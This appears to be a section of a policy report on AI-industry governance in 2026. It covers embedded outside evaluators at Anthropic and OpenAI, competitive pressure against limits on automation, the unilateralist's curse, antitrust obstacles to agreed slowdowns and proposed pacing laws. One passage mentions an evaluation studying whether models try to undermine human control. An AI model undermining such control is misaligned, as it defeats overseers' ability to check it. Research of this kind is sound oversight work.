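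### Embedded evaluators

A second safety practice spread within weeks. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on September 12. The two companies carried out their promises a month apart.

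Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

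OpenAI's version is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control, under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise.

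Altman's pledge came so soon after Amodei's that it was very probably a response to it, but the programme may have other causes. OpenAI presents it as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI had also let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4 in 2023. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers an earlier pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Anthropic's commitment therefore probably sped up a change that was already under way, and gave critics a standard for judging OpenAI's version.

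Anthropic's new arrangement with METR is also weaker than the comparison with banks suggests. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no powers that Anthropic could not take away. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the company. METR's first assessment under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (published November 5, 2026), reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions.

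### Has any limit on automation spread?

Frameworks and evaluators deal with dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and neither stops a company from replacing its accounts department with AI. The closest thing to a shared standard that affects how much work AI takes over is the requirement for human review in Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies, but it covers few jobs and preserves little human work in those. Claude Code used to ask before each action by default, but this did not become a standard, and Anthropic itself abandoned it.

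Measurement of AI use has spread further. Anthropic began publishing its Economic Index in February 2025. That July, Microsoft published a study of which occupations used its Copilot assistant, and in September OpenAI published one on ChatGPT. This research helps governments see how AI is being used, and it may also help developers find new customers.

Developers have not asked for laws that limit automation either. In June 2026, Amodei called lasting job loss "undesirable and dangerous". He proposed better statistics, insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs, tax incentives for employers to keep staff, and long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Some of these measures would slow automation by making workers cheaper to keep. They would apply to every developer's customers, as a tax on automation would, but the government would have to pay for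 them.

Some states have passed laws that reserve particular tasks for people. Since 2025, California has barred health insurers from denying care as medically unnecessary on the basis of an algorithm alone, and Illinois has banned AI from providing therapy. Doctors' and social workers' associations, whose members' work was at stake, campaigned for these laws. A developer that did the same would be campaigning for limits on its own sales.

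Most customers hardly notice safety practices, so these spread more easily than limits on automation. A bank gets the same answers from Claude whether or not METR has desks at Anthropic. But a limit on automation takes away part of what the bank is paying for, and each developer that adopts the limit makes it more profitable for the rest not to. Suppose four developers each earn $25 million a year from some use of AI, and whenever one withdraws, 80 percent of its business moves to those that remain. After the first withdrawal, the other three earn about $32 million each. After the third, the last developer earns about $80 million, so it would give up more than three times as much by withdrawing as the first did.

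### Why launches spread faster

When one developer launches a useful new product, by contrast, its rivals have more reason to offer one too. They lose customers until they match it, and they learn that people want it, as they did with Claude Code.

ChatGPT shows how one firm's release can push rivals to follow. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared setting off a race. Google had also built a capable chatbot and not released it. OpenAI put ChatGPT online as a research preview on November 30, 2022, and it attracted more than a million users in five days. Google and Anthropic both opened their chatbots to the public the following March. Anthropic's restraint had delayed the race by a few months at most, and OpenAI ended that delay on its own.

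In February 2026, Anthropic released plugins that let its office agent, Cowork, handle routine legal and financial documents. Shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell information and software to lawyers and other professionals, fell sharply. OpenAI updated Codex early the same month and soon afterwards released Frontier, a platform for running agents that automate many business processes.

Brookings considers the fall in the shares probably an overreaction, since most law firms will still want an outside supplier to check and maintain important software. Share prices are also a poor measure of automation, because RELX could lose business to Anthropic without any lawyer doing less work. Anthropic and OpenAI released their products too close together for one to have copied the other. Brookings explains that as models become more alike, developers need the income from finished applications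 to pay for their data centres. That need would have led OpenAI into office software whatever Anthropic did. As with ChatGPT, a launch probably affects when such products appear more than whether they do.

### One to start, all to stop

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) analysed a general form of this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. They all want what is best for the world, but each can only roughly estimate whether the action would do more good than harm. If each acts on their own estimate, the action happens as soon as the most optimistic person favours it, even if everyone else is right to hold back.

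If the action is in fact harmful and each of N people independently has a probability p of misjudging it, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 10 percent, the probability is 10 percent for one person, 41 percent for five and 65 percent for ten.

Bostrom and colleagues also consider the reverse case, in which a plan works only if everyone takes part. A pause in AI development is such a plan. If five developers each have a 90 percent chance of keeping to a pause, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five do so is only 59 percent. The same five developers are therefore likely to launch too readily and pause too rarely, even if each is usually right.

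The proposed remedy is for people in this position to give weight to one another's judgement. They could discuss the decision, vote on it, or ask themselves why nobody else has acted. A developer about to release something its rivals have built and held back should consider that they may have seen a danger it missed.

AI companies fit the model of the unilateralist's curse imperfectly. They share information and hire from one another, so their mistakes are not independent, and they may all be wrong together. They also compete for money, so they have a reason to launch even when they agree about the harm. The curse applies only to harmful actions, and many people have benefited from ChatGPT. If a new product is good for the world, it helps that one company can release it while the others hesitate.

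### Why developers cannot simply agree

If each developer is reluctant to stop alone, they could agree to stop together, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and courts treat an agreement to limit output or fix prices as one of the clearest violations, even if it serves a good cause. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule against competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

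Companies do not break antitrust law by reaching the same decision separately or by lobbying together for legislation. Four developers may jointly ask Congress to limit AI agents in accounting, but they cannot legally agree to stop selling those agents. An agreement on common safety tests is easier to defend because it does not have to reduce what anyone sells.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, publicly backed Amodei's call to slow AI development. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this support amounted to an illegal agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

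To win, the subscribers will have to show that the companies reached an agreement and did not merely express similar opinions. Even a weak case can discourage executives from discussing the subject. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it safer for companies to share test results or agree on how to verify a pause. It probably wouldn't cover a promise to automate fewer jobs, which is much closer to an ordinary agreement to sell less.

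### Pacing by law

A law avoids the antitrust problem and covers developers that would otherwise hold out. The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed several ways to do this within the United States. One would require developers to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish. Another would let them use only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.

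The first of these rules would slow the arrival of more capable models but could increase automation in the meantime. A developer that now uses half of its computing power to serve customers could handle 40 percent more use if it raised that share to 70 percent. It would probably have to cut prices to sell that much. Businesses would then automate more of the work that current models can do, but work that only later models could do would stay with people longer.

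In November, Amodei proposed federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on the use of AI to improve AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. Anthropic presents its recent measures, including its training delay, as first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. If Congress passed the legislation, Anthropic's rivals would have to bear similar burdens.

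David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, for example by making them too expensive for new competitors. The objection has some force. Anthropic leads in American business spending on AI and already has staff for testing and audits, so new rules would cost it less than they would cost a company trying to catch up. A threshold based on computing power or revenue would exempt small firms, but a serious challenger would still have to comply. But Anthropic would also have to obey the speed limits, and a leader has the most to lose from a rule that slows the most advanced AI work. Its commercial interest is a reason to examine the details of the rules, but it does not show that they would fail.

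Sacks's objection and Amodei's reasons for the plan both concern safety and competition, not how much work AI should do. Amodei's proposal of June 2026 would let the government block a model only for risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. This limit is meant to prevent political abuse. A model that could do the work of every bookkeeper in the country would pass if it posed no serious risk in these areas.
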